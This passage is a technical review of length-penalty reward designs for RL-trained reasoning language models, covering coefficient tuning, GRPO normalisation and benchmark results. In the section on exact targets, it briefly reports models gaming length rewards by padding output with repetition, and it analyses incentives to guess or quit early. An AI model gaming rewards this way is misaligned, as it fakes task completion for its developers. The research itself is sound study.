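which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout in the group to −0.5 for the longest. Correct rollouts get the whole score. For wrong ones a positive score becomes zero, so a short failure earns no bonus, but a long failure still loses up to 0.5. When the length score has a weight of 1, as in Liu and colleagues' notation, every correct rollout beats every wrong one by at least half a point, which flat subtraction can't guarantee. Among failures, though, the longer ones still come off worse, so a group with no correct answer pushes the model away from long attempts.

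Relative scoring has another weakness, which gating does not fix. If two correct rollouts take 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they receive +0.5 and −0.5, the same scores as if they had taken 1,000 and 10,000. The longest answer is penalized however short the answers become, so the pressure to shorten them continues.

Li and colleagues tried Kimi k1.5's reward but left out the results because training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the reward's penalty on wrong answers. But another relative reward, published by Arora and Zanette in 2025, also did badly in their experiments, even though it penalizes only correct rollouts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, plain GRPO scored 87.2%, while Arora and Zanette's reward scored 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the strength of the penalty. On the much harder 2024 AIME, all three runs scored about 41%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern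 with the same reward. Early in training, accuracy fell while total reward rose, and the model became too brief mainly on simple questions. On an easy prompt, nearly every rollout is correct and therefore subject to the length penalty, so rewards differ mainly by length until errors appear.

Arora and Zanette's reward does not always cause this damage. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a different algorithm and easier questions, and the model's MATH500 accuracy went from 82.9% to 83.2%. All of these comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival reward, who may have put less care into tuning the baselines that collapsed.

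Li and colleagues' own method, GR³, multiplies the task reward by 1/(1 + λ × length / average length of the group), where λ is the coefficient they call α. It scored 44.0% on AIME with 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for plain GRPO, a gain of one problem in thirty. On MATH500 it scored 88.7% with fewer than half the tokens. Additive penalties lowered task reward at every λ they tried. In GR³, λ still sets the trade-off between task reward and length, although they say that multiplication eliminates the trade-off coefficient. Their experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

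### Limits and targets

Truncation penalises length without a formula. The developer cuts rollouts off at a fixed length during training and counts unfinished answers as wrong. Liu and colleagues did this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers to maths problems averaged 10,177 tokens.

| Limit in training | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average tokens | MATH500 | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
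| Original model | 56.9% | 10,177 | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 2,915 | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 52.3% | 2,009 | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 1,646 | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The 8,192-token limit cut token use by 71% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, a strong result for such a crude method. Most of the accuracy loss was on hard problems. More than 75% of AIME answers ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, and at the tightest limit the model lost a third of its AIME successes but only a fourteenth of those on MATH500. Truncation gives the same reward to a wrong answer and to a correct method that needs more tokens than the limit allows. DAPO, another RL recipe, makes the cutoff less abrupt with a penalty that grows gradually over the last stretch before the limit.

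Liu and colleagues' *step bonus* keeps the target length but doesn't penalize correct answers that exceed it. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.5 if it fits the target, and the model may write well beyond the target, for example up to 16,384 tokens with a target of 4,096. On the easy worked task, the model has a 98% chance of success at the target, so it has good reason to finish within it. On the hard one, stopping at the target gives an expected reward of 0.30, while using all 16,384 tokens gives 0.48, so the model has reason to keep thinking. Liu and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and length than any earlier method they tested. Once an answer fits the target, shortening it further earns nothing, which removes the constant pressure to shorten that relative scoring creates. However, the designer must guess a sensible target, and the bonus encourages the model to cut its thinking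 short on tasks that need slightly more than the target.

L1 serves a different purpose, which is to let the user set the length. Under L1-Exact, falling short of the target is penalized as much as exceeding it by the same amount, so with a target of 2,000 tokens B outscores A, and even the long failure D outscores the short failure C. RecGPT's developers rejected exact targets because a model can meet them by padding its output with repetition. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models exploit length rewards with enough training, though a repetition penalty reduces the problem.

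L1-Max treats the stated target length as a soft limit. It rewards only correct answers, and rewards them less as they approach and pass the target. Liu and colleagues print the length difference with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward extra length. In their runs, training was stable with at most 4,096 tokens per answer, but with 16,384 the reward fluctuated and L1-Max performed worse than other methods. Over the wider range, the model gets too few training examples near any given target.

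### How steeply the penalty rises

All the worked examples so far used a linear penalty. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three penalty curves for a model that reasons in rounds. The model writes a summary at the end of each round, and the next round starts from only the question and that summary. The penalty depends on the number of rounds n, which is at most five. With x = (n − 1)/5, the reward for a correct answer is 1 − x² under the quadratic curve, 1 − x under the linear one, and 1 − log₂(1 + x) under the logarithmic one. The reward for a wrong answer is zero.

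| Rounds used | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If the model succeeds half the time after one round, a second round is worthwhile under the quadratic curve if it raises the success rate above 52%. The threshold is 62.5% under the linear curve and 68% under the logarithmic one.

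The quadratic curve gave the steadiest training and the best final accuracy. With the other two, accuracy improved for a while and then fell. It collapsed near the end of training on MATH500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME under the linear curve, and fell clearly on both AIME sets under the logarithmic curve. In both runs the number of rounds dropped quickly, and the efficiency factor rose as the task reward fell. Yan and colleagues had chosen multiplication to stop the model from sacrificing accuracy by quitting early, but their comparison shows that it doesn't always do so. The logarithmic curve imposes a larger penalty than the linear one, yet accuracy fell more sharply under the linear one, so steepness can't be the whole explanation.

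Even the quadratic penalty lowered performance compared with rewarding correctness alone. The figures below are averages over three maths benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correctness only | 54.0% | 20,000 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | With quadratic factor | 50.6% | 10,700 | 44.0% |
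| 4 billion parameters | Correctness only | 58.7% | 15,700 | 52.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | With quadratic factor | 56.7% | 10,300 | 49.1% |

A quadratic curve also has a theoretical advantage. Its slope is zero at the start, so it barely penalizes the first bit of extra thinking. If a designer applied it to tokens, the guessing threshold p′(0)/p(0) would disappear, so answering at once would never be best on tasks where a little thought helps. Answering at once would still be best on some tasks where only a long stretch of work helps.

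Ling and colleagues chose the opposite shape. A correct answer earns 1 + λ/length^γ (they write α for λ), and a wrong one earns 0. With λ = 4 and γ = 0.5, cutting an answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.07 to the reward, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds 0.008. They reasoned that long answers usually belong to hard questions, so the reward should do little to shorten them. After training on grade-school word problems, their 7-billion-parameter model used 218 tokens on such problems instead of 1,629, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME, it used 29% fewer tokens and its accuracy hardly changed.

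But the curve is steepest for the shortest answers, and guesses are short. On a four-option question, a ten-token guess that is right 25% of the time earns 0.566 on average, slightly more than the 0.563 for a 1,000-token solution that is right 50% of the time. This weakness doesn't show up on word problems with open answers, because blind guesses almost never succeed there.

A discount factor can act as an unintended cost term. If each token multiplies the value of a later correct answer by γ, the reward is correct × γ^length, a multiplicative penalty under which the reward falls exponentially with length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports that with a lower γ for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

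### Matching the form to the task

A multiplicative bonus with a generous budget is the safest starting point when a program can mark answers right or wrong and blind guesses rarely succeed, because it gives no reward for a quick failure and limits how heavily extra work is penalized. Graded tasks also need a quality threshold, and with multiple-choice training sets the bonus should shrink slowly at first. Flat subtraction makes sense mainly when the penalty matches what users would really pay and part of the goal is for the model to abandon hopeless tasks.

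| Form | In its favour | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subtraction | Counts the tokens of failed attempts, as the user's bill does | Faster failure on hard tasks, and guessing at a low price |
| Subtraction from correct rollouts, or multiplicative penalty | A quick failure earns nothing | Guessing where guesses often succeed; endless attempts at hopeless tasks |
| Multiplicative bonus | The budget caps the price | The same, with more guessing if the budget is too small |
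| Relative to the group | Needs no estimate of the right length | Pressure that never ends, with errors appearing on easy questions |
| Step bonus | No reward for shortening below the target | Squeezing work that needs slightly more than the target |
| Truncation | Needs no new reward term and shortens training rollouts | Unlearning methods that work but need room |
| Exact target | The user controls the length | Padding, and unstable training over a wide range of targets |

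## Setting the strength of the cost term

λ sets how much accuracy the model can trade for a given reduction in tokens. This trade-off is easy to calculate with the multiplicative bonus, because failed attempts get no reward.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model can use a short method on a task, which succeeds with probability q and saves a share s_short of the token budget, or a long method, which succeeds with probability p and saves s_long. If the reward is correct × (1 + λ × share saved), the short method earns more on average when

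q(1 + λs_short) > p(1 + λs_long)

If the short method saves 80% of the budget and the long one saves nothing, the short method has the higher expected reward once q/p exceeds 1/(1 + 0.8λ).

| λ | Short method wins above this share of the long method's success | Same threshold if the long method succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 86.5% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 56% | 50% |

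With a bonus of 1, which at most doubles the reward for a correct answer, a model that maximized this reward would succeed just over 50% of the time when it could have succeeded 90% of the time.

The formula can also be applied to measured success rates. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of simple queries correctly with thinking on and 95.9% with it off. If thinking uses the whole budget and answering directly saves nearly all of it, direct answers get a higher average reward at any λ above 98.1/95.9 − 1, or about 0.023. On the hard problems, where the model's accuracy was 47.7% with thinking and 14.0% without, λ would have to exceed 2.4. If all tasks were of these two kinds, almost any λ between the two values would favor direct answers on the simple queries and thinking on the hard problems, but in practice questions of intermediate difficulty narrow the range.

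### Ranking every correct answer first is not enough

Some designers choose λ so that any correct answer outscores any wrong one. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) keeps its length coefficient below 0.5 for this reason. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, keep theirs below 1 and use the reward

correct × (1 − λσ(z))

where z is the rollout's length minus the average length of correct rollouts for the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this into a number between 0 and 1. (They write α for λ.) At λ = 0.4, a correct answer scores more than 0.6 however long it is, and a wrong answer scores 0.

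This guarantee applies to finished answers, but the model has to choose a method before it is clear whether the method will work. If one method's answers are one standard deviation shorter than average and another's are one standard deviation longer, their correct answers score 0.89 and 0.71 at λ = 0.4. The shorter method then earns a higher average reward if it succeeds more than 79% as often as the longer one. The policy with the highest average reward may therefore produce up to about a fifth fewer correct answers than the longer method would, even though every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one.

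Arora and Zanette also analyze a simplified setting to show how their reward can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. They assume that the model can learn any distribution over a fixed list of responses to each prompt, and that each list contains a correct response. The best policy can then always answer correctly, so only the length of its response is left to choose. These assumptions exclude the case that matters most for setting λ, in which the model must choose between a method that is right 90% of the time and a shorter one that is right 80% of the time, and can't predict which answers will be right.

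### Why coefficients from different papers don't compare

A multiplicative bonus of λ on the share of the budget saved is equivalent to a multiplicative penalty of λ/(1 + λ) on the share used. The two values are close when λ is small, so a bonus of 0.05 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.048. But a bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.5, and no finite bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

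Other differences between formulas matter more. The next table uses a coefficient of 0.2 throughout. Every row except the last compares a method that uses the whole budget with one that uses a fifth of it.

| Reward with a coefficient of 0.2 | Short method wins above this share of the long method's success |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative bonus | 86% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 83% |
| Flat subtraction, long method succeeds 90% of the time | 82% |
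| Flat subtraction, long method succeeds 30% of the time | 47% |
| Arora and Zanette's reward, lengths one standard deviation either side of average | 90% |

Under flat subtraction, the short method earns a higher average reward whenever the loss in success rate is smaller than λ times the extra share of the budget it saves. In this example, that threshold is 16 percentage points, which is less than a fifth of the successes on a task the model usually solves but more than half on a task it solves 30% of the time.

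The same λ can also produce different penalties per token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* divides length by the maximum response length, so λ = 0.2 penalizes every thousand tokens by 0.012 when the maximum is 16,384 tokens and by 0.049 when it is 4,096. Arora and Zanette divide by the standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to a prompt, so the penalty near the average length is λ/4 per standard deviation. With λ = 0.2, that is 0.025 per thousand tokens if the standard deviation is 2,000 tokens and 0.25 if it is 200. This scaling reduces the penalty per token on hard prompts, where lengths vary widely, but it also increases the penalty as training makes the answers more similar in length.

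The shape of the length term matters too. *Think Right* (2025) rewards correct rollouts more if they are shorter than the median for their prompt. Qwen3-4B scored 25.3% on AIME with a linear length reward and 31.9% with a gentle S-shaped one, at nearly the same response length. A steeper S-curve did better still. Training with the linear reward made the model less accurate on all three benchmarks tested. That reward also had no lower limit, so shape may not explain the whole gap between the linear and S-shaped rewards.

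Plotting accuracy against average length, with one point for each trained model, is therefore a more informative way to compare methods than comparing their coefficients. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares length-control methods this way, using models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

### From an acceptable loss to a coefficient

The designer can start from the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and work back to λ. Let a be that loss as a share of current successes, so that a = 5% means falling from 80% to 76%, or from 40% to 38%. If the shortest plausible method saves a share s of the budget, the break-even formula gives

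λ = a / ((1 − a) × s)

| Largest acceptable relative loss | λ if the short method saves 80% | λ that is safe for any saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.139 | 0.111 |

The last column follows from bounds on the reward. The most accurate policy, with success rate p, has an expected reward of at least p. A policy with success rate q has an expected reward of at most (1 + λ)q, even if its answers use no tokens. The policy with the highest reward therefore has a success rate of at least p/(1 + λ). If training finds that policy, λ = 0.05 can eliminate at most 4.8% of successes. This limit applies only to the training tasks and to success as the checker measures it.

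The user's bill gives a second estimate. In the earlier pricing example, a user who valued a correct answer at a dollar had a matching price of 0.0036 per thousand tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, this gives a penalty coefficient of 0.0576, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.061. If the two estimates disagree, the smaller one is the safer starting value.

The designer then trains several models with λ around the estimate, such as a quarter, half, one, two and four times its value. One run should have λ = 0. RL alone often raises accuracy, so without this run a designer may not notice that the penalty has reduced the gain. In the main results of *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model averaged 65.0% over four maths benchmarks. Training with a linear length penalty left it at 64.6%, which looks like almost no loss,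 but training on correctness alone raised it to 68.1%. The two runs used different algorithms, so the 3.5-point gap isn't a clean measure of the penalty's effect.

Other length pressures can distort the comparison. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* switches off its algorithm's built-in penalty for overlong answers and sets the token cap so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceed it at the start of training. Each run should also continue until length and accuracy settle. The shopping-search predictor trained with a flat penalty had lost almost no quality partway through training but lost much more later.

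### What the published sweeps found

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with λ from 0 to 0.4. As λ increased, answers gradually became shorter and less accurate. They highlight a version of the 7-billion-parameter model whose token savings were largest on the easiest questions, as intended. It used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy, and 16% fewer on the 2024 AIME, with slightly higher accuracy.

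These models had only 100 steps of RL. Their final length depends on when training stopped as well as on λ, because a relative length score never stops rewarding shorter answers. Li and colleagues found much larger losses with the same reward, so a trade-off that is gradual in one set-up can be steep in another.

In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) test different balances between separate rewards for correctness and length. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on grade-school problems with a weighted sum of correctness, length and formatting rewards. The length reward is highest at a target length and falls linearly to zero at no tokens and at twice the target. It applies to wrong answers too. The target shrinks from 256 tokens to 87 during training.

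| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 83.55% | 258.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 85.37% | 92.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 87.34% | 93.5 |

The second weighting cuts the relative weight on length to a quarter of its value under the first, yet answers grew by only about one token because the target had already fixed the length. The weights matter mainly when accuracy and the target conflict. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, the first weighting gives 0.6 to a wrong answer of the target length and only 0.3 to a correct answer twice as long. The second weighting swaps these two scores. Accuracy differed by only two points, probably because 87 tokens are enough for most grade-school problems, so the conflict seldom arises. On two variants of the same problems, accuracy was also one to two points higher with the heavier weight on correctness.

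Hammoud and colleagues also tried a length reward that stays at its maximum for any answer within the target length. Across five benchmarks, average answer length fell from 135 tokens to 94, and average accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.0%. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 30.8%. An immediate wrong answer earns the full length reward under this flat version, which the original shape prevents.

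Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, look at a sharper choice, in which the model either reasons or leaves its reasoning block empty and answers directly. The reward for a correct answer is 1 + λ × f, minus a constant for each question. (They write δ for λ.) For a direct answer, f is 1. For a reasoned one it is

f = e^(−0.9 × success rate × tokens used / usual tokens)

where the success rate and usual length come from a reference model's attempts at the same question. The bonus for a reasoned answer therefore shrinks faster on easy questions.

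They trained with λ = 0.05. Suppose the reference model solves a question 80% of the time and the model being trained reasons for the usual length. Answering directly then earns a higher average reward if it succeeds at least 97.6% as often as reasoning does. For a question the reference model solves 10% of the time, the threshold is 99.6%. With λ = 1, the thresholds would be 74% and 96%, respectively.

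When Shim and colleagues varied λ, smaller values made training steadier and avoided both an excessive collapse into direct answering and overlong reasoning. They also tried a separate bonus for direct answers, and larger bonuses tended to lower validation accuracy. On hard questions, the shared bonus gives little incentive to skip reasoning, even at λ = 1, so any collapse there would probably carry over from easier questions. Their training method forces half of all rollouts to use reasoning and half to answer directly, which keeps the model from settling on one mode too early.

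With λ = 0.05, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME, and its pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct) rose from 46.0% to 56.0%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the bonus, because DeepScaleR-Preview, a model of the same size trained with RL on the same problems, scored 58.0% with even fewer tokens.

### Small jumps that add up to a slope

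In theory, the best policy for any one kind of question changes abruptly at the value of λ where one method overtakes another. A training set that mixes many kinds can still produce a smooth curve. Suppose four kinds of question are equally common. The long method always succeeds, and the short one uses a fifth as many tokens. The long method again earns no bonus for saving tokens.

| Short method's success on this kind | λ at which the short method takes over | Total tokens saved by then | Total accuracy lost by then |
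|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.013 | 20% | 0.25 points |
| 95% | 0.066 | 40% | 1.5 points |
| 85% | 0.22 | 60% | 5.25 points |
| 50% | 1.25 | 80% | 17.75 points |

Each switch to a shorter answer saves the same number of tokens, but the last loses fifty times as much accuracy as the first. A sweep confined to small values of λ will therefore show savings with almost no loss of accuracy, and extending that trend to larger values will underestimate the loss. With hundreds of kinds of question, the individual steps merge into a smooth curve. If the model instead learns one habit for all of them, such as starting every answer without reasoning, the switches happen together and accuracy drops abruptly.

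The published sweeps are consistent with this, but they test too few values to show where performance would drop sharply. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* compared only λ values of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found nearly identical accuracy and length throughout training. It concludes that the method doesn't need precise tuning, but two neighbouring values can't establish that. A flat sweep may also reflect the algorithm more than the model's tolerance for brevity, because under standard GRPO, λ cancels out when every rollout in a group is correct.

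Peng and colleagues tested coefficients (β in their notation, λ here) of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with 1.5-billion-parameter models. Token use fell with each increase. Accuracy on MATH500 rose between 0.2 and 0.3, reaching 86.5%, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 24.9% to 23.1% between 0.2 and 0.5. They conclude that any increase hurts accuracy on the harder test, but they ran its 30 problems 16 times each, so the fall amounts to about nine attempts out of 480. Their headline model scored 26.5% on the AIME, 1.6 points above the best result in the sweep, a gap almost as large as the fall.

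### What an average can hide

Shim and colleagues' results for AdaptThink, an earlier method for choosing between reasoning and direct answers, show how an average can hide a loss. They tested a version with a coefficient of 0.05, the same value they used in their own method, though the formulas differ. All three models below have 1.5 billion parameters, and MATH-500 questions range from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5.

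| MATH-500 level | Original model: accuracy, tokens | AdaptThink: accuracy, tokens | When2Think: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1%, 1,199 | 94.4%, 512 | 95.8%, 619 |
| 2 | 91.8%, 1,724 | 92.0%, 510 | 92.9%, 862 |
| 3 | 85.7%, 2,530 | 89.3%, 1,029 | 90.5%, 1,447 |
| 4 | 79.4%, 4,006 | 80.0%, 1,477 | 84.5%, 2,277 |
| 5 | 71.0%, 6,830 | 65.2%, 2,525 | 70.7%, 4,554 |
| Mean of the five levels | 84.0% | 84.2% | 86.9% |

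AdaptThink's mean rose slightly, but it lost 5.8 points on the hardest questions. It answered 48% of the 2024 AIME questions without reasoning, while When2Think reasoned about all of them. Shim and colleagues were testing a rival method and used one training run per model. The loss also depends on the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AdaptThink raised pass@3 on the 2024 AIME from 60.0% to 68.0%. A λ chosen for one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

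Hammoud and colleagues' results contain a more extreme case. They lowered the target length from 256 to 87 tokens in several ways.

| How the target fell | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One large drop halfway through training | 86.8% | 9.8% |
| Three proportional steps | 86.2% | 37.4% |
| Seven proportional steps | 84.7% | 38.4% |
| About three equal steps | 86.3% | 42.8% |

A developer who tested only grade-school problems would pick the first schedule, which scores highest on GSM8K but by far the lowest on competition problems.

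Such losses can occur even with a small λ if the model learns to use one method for every question. Suppose that 95% of the training questions are easy, with 98% success by either a long or a short method. The other 5% are hard, with 60% success by the long method and none by the short one. Always using the long method succeeds 96.1% of the time and, if it saves none of the budget, earns a reward of 0.961. Always using the short method succeeds 93.1% of the time and, at λ = 0.05 with 80% of the budget saved, earns 0.968. The short method therefore earns more even though it fails every hard question, and average accuracy drops by only three points. A model that used the long method only on hard questions would earn 0.998, more than either, but training has to find that policy first.

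A length penalty can reduce accuracy more on easy questions than on hard ones. In Peng and colleagues' runs with a linear penalty, one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, while its accuracy on the harder 2025 AIME rose from 21.9% to 23.3%. A second model lost 9.7 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on the AIME. Results should therefore be reported separately for each level of difficulty, including the easiest.

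Combined scores for accuracy and efficiency also contain an exchange rate, so they don't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues use a score that starts with the share of tokens saved, then adds three times any relative gain in accuracy or subtracts five times any relative loss. At that rate, saving 80% of the tokens makes up for losing 16% of the successes, about the same trade as a bonus of 0.24. The model with the linear penalty averaged 64.6% and gets a score of 0.25, while the one without it averaged 68.1% but gets only 0.23. A developer who will accept at most a 2% loss shouldn't choose λ by such a score.

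### What developers of large models disclose

The sweeps above use models of at most 14 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models sometimes say they use a length penalty but give less detail about its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a length penalty among the rewards for both reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a "reduced length penalty" to explore longer thinking.

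DeepSeek reports that the standard model performs about as well as GPT-5, and that Speciale surpasses GPT-5 and reasons about as well as Gemini 3.0 Pro. Speciale also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics. DeepSeek calls Speciale a high-compute variant and attributes its results to the relaxed length limits.

The comparison can't show how much the weaker penalty contributed. Speciale trained only on reasoning data, while the standard model's final RL stage also covered agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. Speciale also used the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for mathematical proofs, and these could raise olympiad scores at any answer length. Its results are consistent with the standard penalty having limited useful reasoning, but better-matched training data could also explain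 them.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on scaling RL to a trillion parameters, found that without explicit length control, the model's answers to simple questions it already got right on its first rollout kept getting longer as training went on. Setting λ to zero therefore has a drawback too, even for very large models. To measure how much a penalty harms a model at that scale, a developer would need to train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same data and task reward, and change only λ.

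## How the training algorithm changes the penalty's effect

A small λ can still produce a heavy penalty, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards before the model learns from them. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward, setting λ to 0.01 in one run and 0.2 in another. At 0.01, length changes the score of a correct answer by less than 0.01, so the policy with the highest reward would give up at most 1% of the successes available to it. Yet this run ended 11 points below plain GRPO on MATH500. Its answers there averaged 1,349 tokens, compared with 1,265 when λ was twenty times as large, so λ had little control over the pressure that was shortening the answers.

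### Why λ cancels

Suppose that every rollout in a group is correct and scores 1 − λℓ, where ℓ is its length. If the lengths have mean ℓ̄ and standard deviation σ, the rewards have mean 1 − λℓ̄ and standard deviation λσ. GRPO then calculates

advantage = (1 − λℓ − (1 − λℓ̄)) / (λσ) = −(ℓ − ℓ̄)/σ

and λ is gone. Two correct answers of 600 and 2,400 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether λ is 1 or 0.0001. Only λ = 0 removes the pressure. (Code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

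When every rollout in a group is correct, λ also cancels for any reward that equals 1 + λ × a length score for correct answers, including the multiplicative bonus. Gating the penalty on correctness doesn't prevent this, because the penalty still applies to every rollout in the group. Under flat subtraction, λ also cancels when every rollout is wrong, so the shortest wrong answer is reinforced equally strongly at any λ. Gating does prevent that, because all the rewards are then zero and the group has no effect on the update.

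When a group contains both right and wrong answers, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness, and λ still controls how strongly length is penalized. The pressure on length therefore jumps when every answer in the group is correct. For example, a group of eight might have six short correct rollouts that score 1, one long correct rollout that scores 1 − λ, and one wrong rollout that scores 0. The last column shows what the long rollout's advantage would be if the wrong rollout had been short and correct.

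| λ | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong | Long correct, with no wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.38 | +0.35 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.11 | −2.63 | −2.65 |
| 0.2 | +0.46 | −0.15 | −2.59 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 | −2.65 |

At λ = 0.01, the same long answer goes from being reinforced almost as much as the short ones to being discouraged exactly as much as a wrong answer was. All-correct groups are most common on easy prompts, which fits Li and colleagues' runs, where Arora and Zanette's reward lowered accuracy on MATH500 but didn't change it on the 2024 AIME.

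That reward's formula is a second source of instability, because the penalty per token grows as answers to easy prompts become more alike in length. Li and colleagues show an answer from one of these runs after 800 steps. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model writes one garbled line of working and answers −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

### Dividing by the batch, or not at all

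*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, still subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. Suppose the model always succeeds on half the prompts in a batch and succeeds half the time on the rest. The batch's standard deviation is then about 0.35, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. In the all-correct group above, the long answer's advantage becomes −0.025 at λ = 0.01 and −0.25 at λ = 0.1, so the pressure from the penalty is again proportional to λ.

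The repair depends on the batch containing enough failures. If the model solves every prompt in the batch on every attempt, the batch's standard deviation is proportional to λ, and λ cancels as before. Leaving out the division avoids this, since the advantage is then −λ(ℓ − ℓ̄). However, the widely used Adam family of optimizers divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a long run of batches where rewards differ only by length would still produce updates of ordinary size.

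Another remedy is to discard the groups in which λ cancels. Li and colleagues drop all-correct groups during training with their own reward, GR³. The drawback is that the model then gets no direct pressure to be brief on prompts it always solves, where much of the waste probably lies. Any shortening on those prompts has to carry over from harder ones.

### How large λ can be before a correct answer counts against itself

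The table also shows a long correct answer being discouraged in a mixed group. The group's mean reward is (7 − λ)/8, so the long correct rollout beats the mean by

(1 − λ) − (7 − λ)/8 = (1 − 7λ)/8

which is negative once λ exceeds 1/7. The update then makes every token of that rollout less likely, including the steps that found the answer. At λ = 0.2 the reward still ranks the long correct answer far above the wrong one, at 0.8 compared with 0, but the sign of the advantage depends on the average, and six short successes have raised the average above 0.8.

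Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, derive the limit for any group. Their reward for a correct rollout is 1 + λs, where s is zero up to a target length and then falls by 1 for each extra token. Wrong rollouts score 0. Let e be the share of rollouts that are wrong, s̄ the average of s over the whole group (counting wrong rollouts as zero) and s_min its lowest value. The group's mean reward is 1 − e + λs̄. A correct rollout has a non-negative advantage if 1 + λs ≥ 1 − e + λs̄, and this is hardest to satisfy for the most overlong one. Solving for λ gives

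λ ≤ e / (s̄ − s_min)

In the group of eight, e = 1/8. If we count the long rollout's excess as one unit, s̄ = −1/8 and s_min = −1, so the limit is (1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7, as before. If no rollout is wrong, e = 0 and the only safe λ is zero.

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that when most of a group is correct, no penalty is small enough to keep every correct rollout's advantage positive. Their proof treats the group's mean reward as the mean of the correct rollouts alone, which is valid only when every rollout is correct. With 15 of 16 rollouts correct, a small enough penalty does keep all 15 advantages positive, and Hu and colleagues' formula shows how small it must be.

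SmartThinker recalculates λ for every group and sets it at the limit. This prevents correct answers from being discouraged, but it also means that the most overlong correct answer always gets an advantage of zero. Suppose four of eight rollouts are wrong, three are correct and short, and one is correct and long. The limit is then 4/7, and the long answer scores 3/7, which is also the group's mean. Plain GRPO would have given it an advantage of +1. On a hard prompt, the method may therefore fail to reinforce a long correct answer that would have been valuable for training. Setting λ to half the limit would still shorten answers while leaving some reinforcement for long correct ones.

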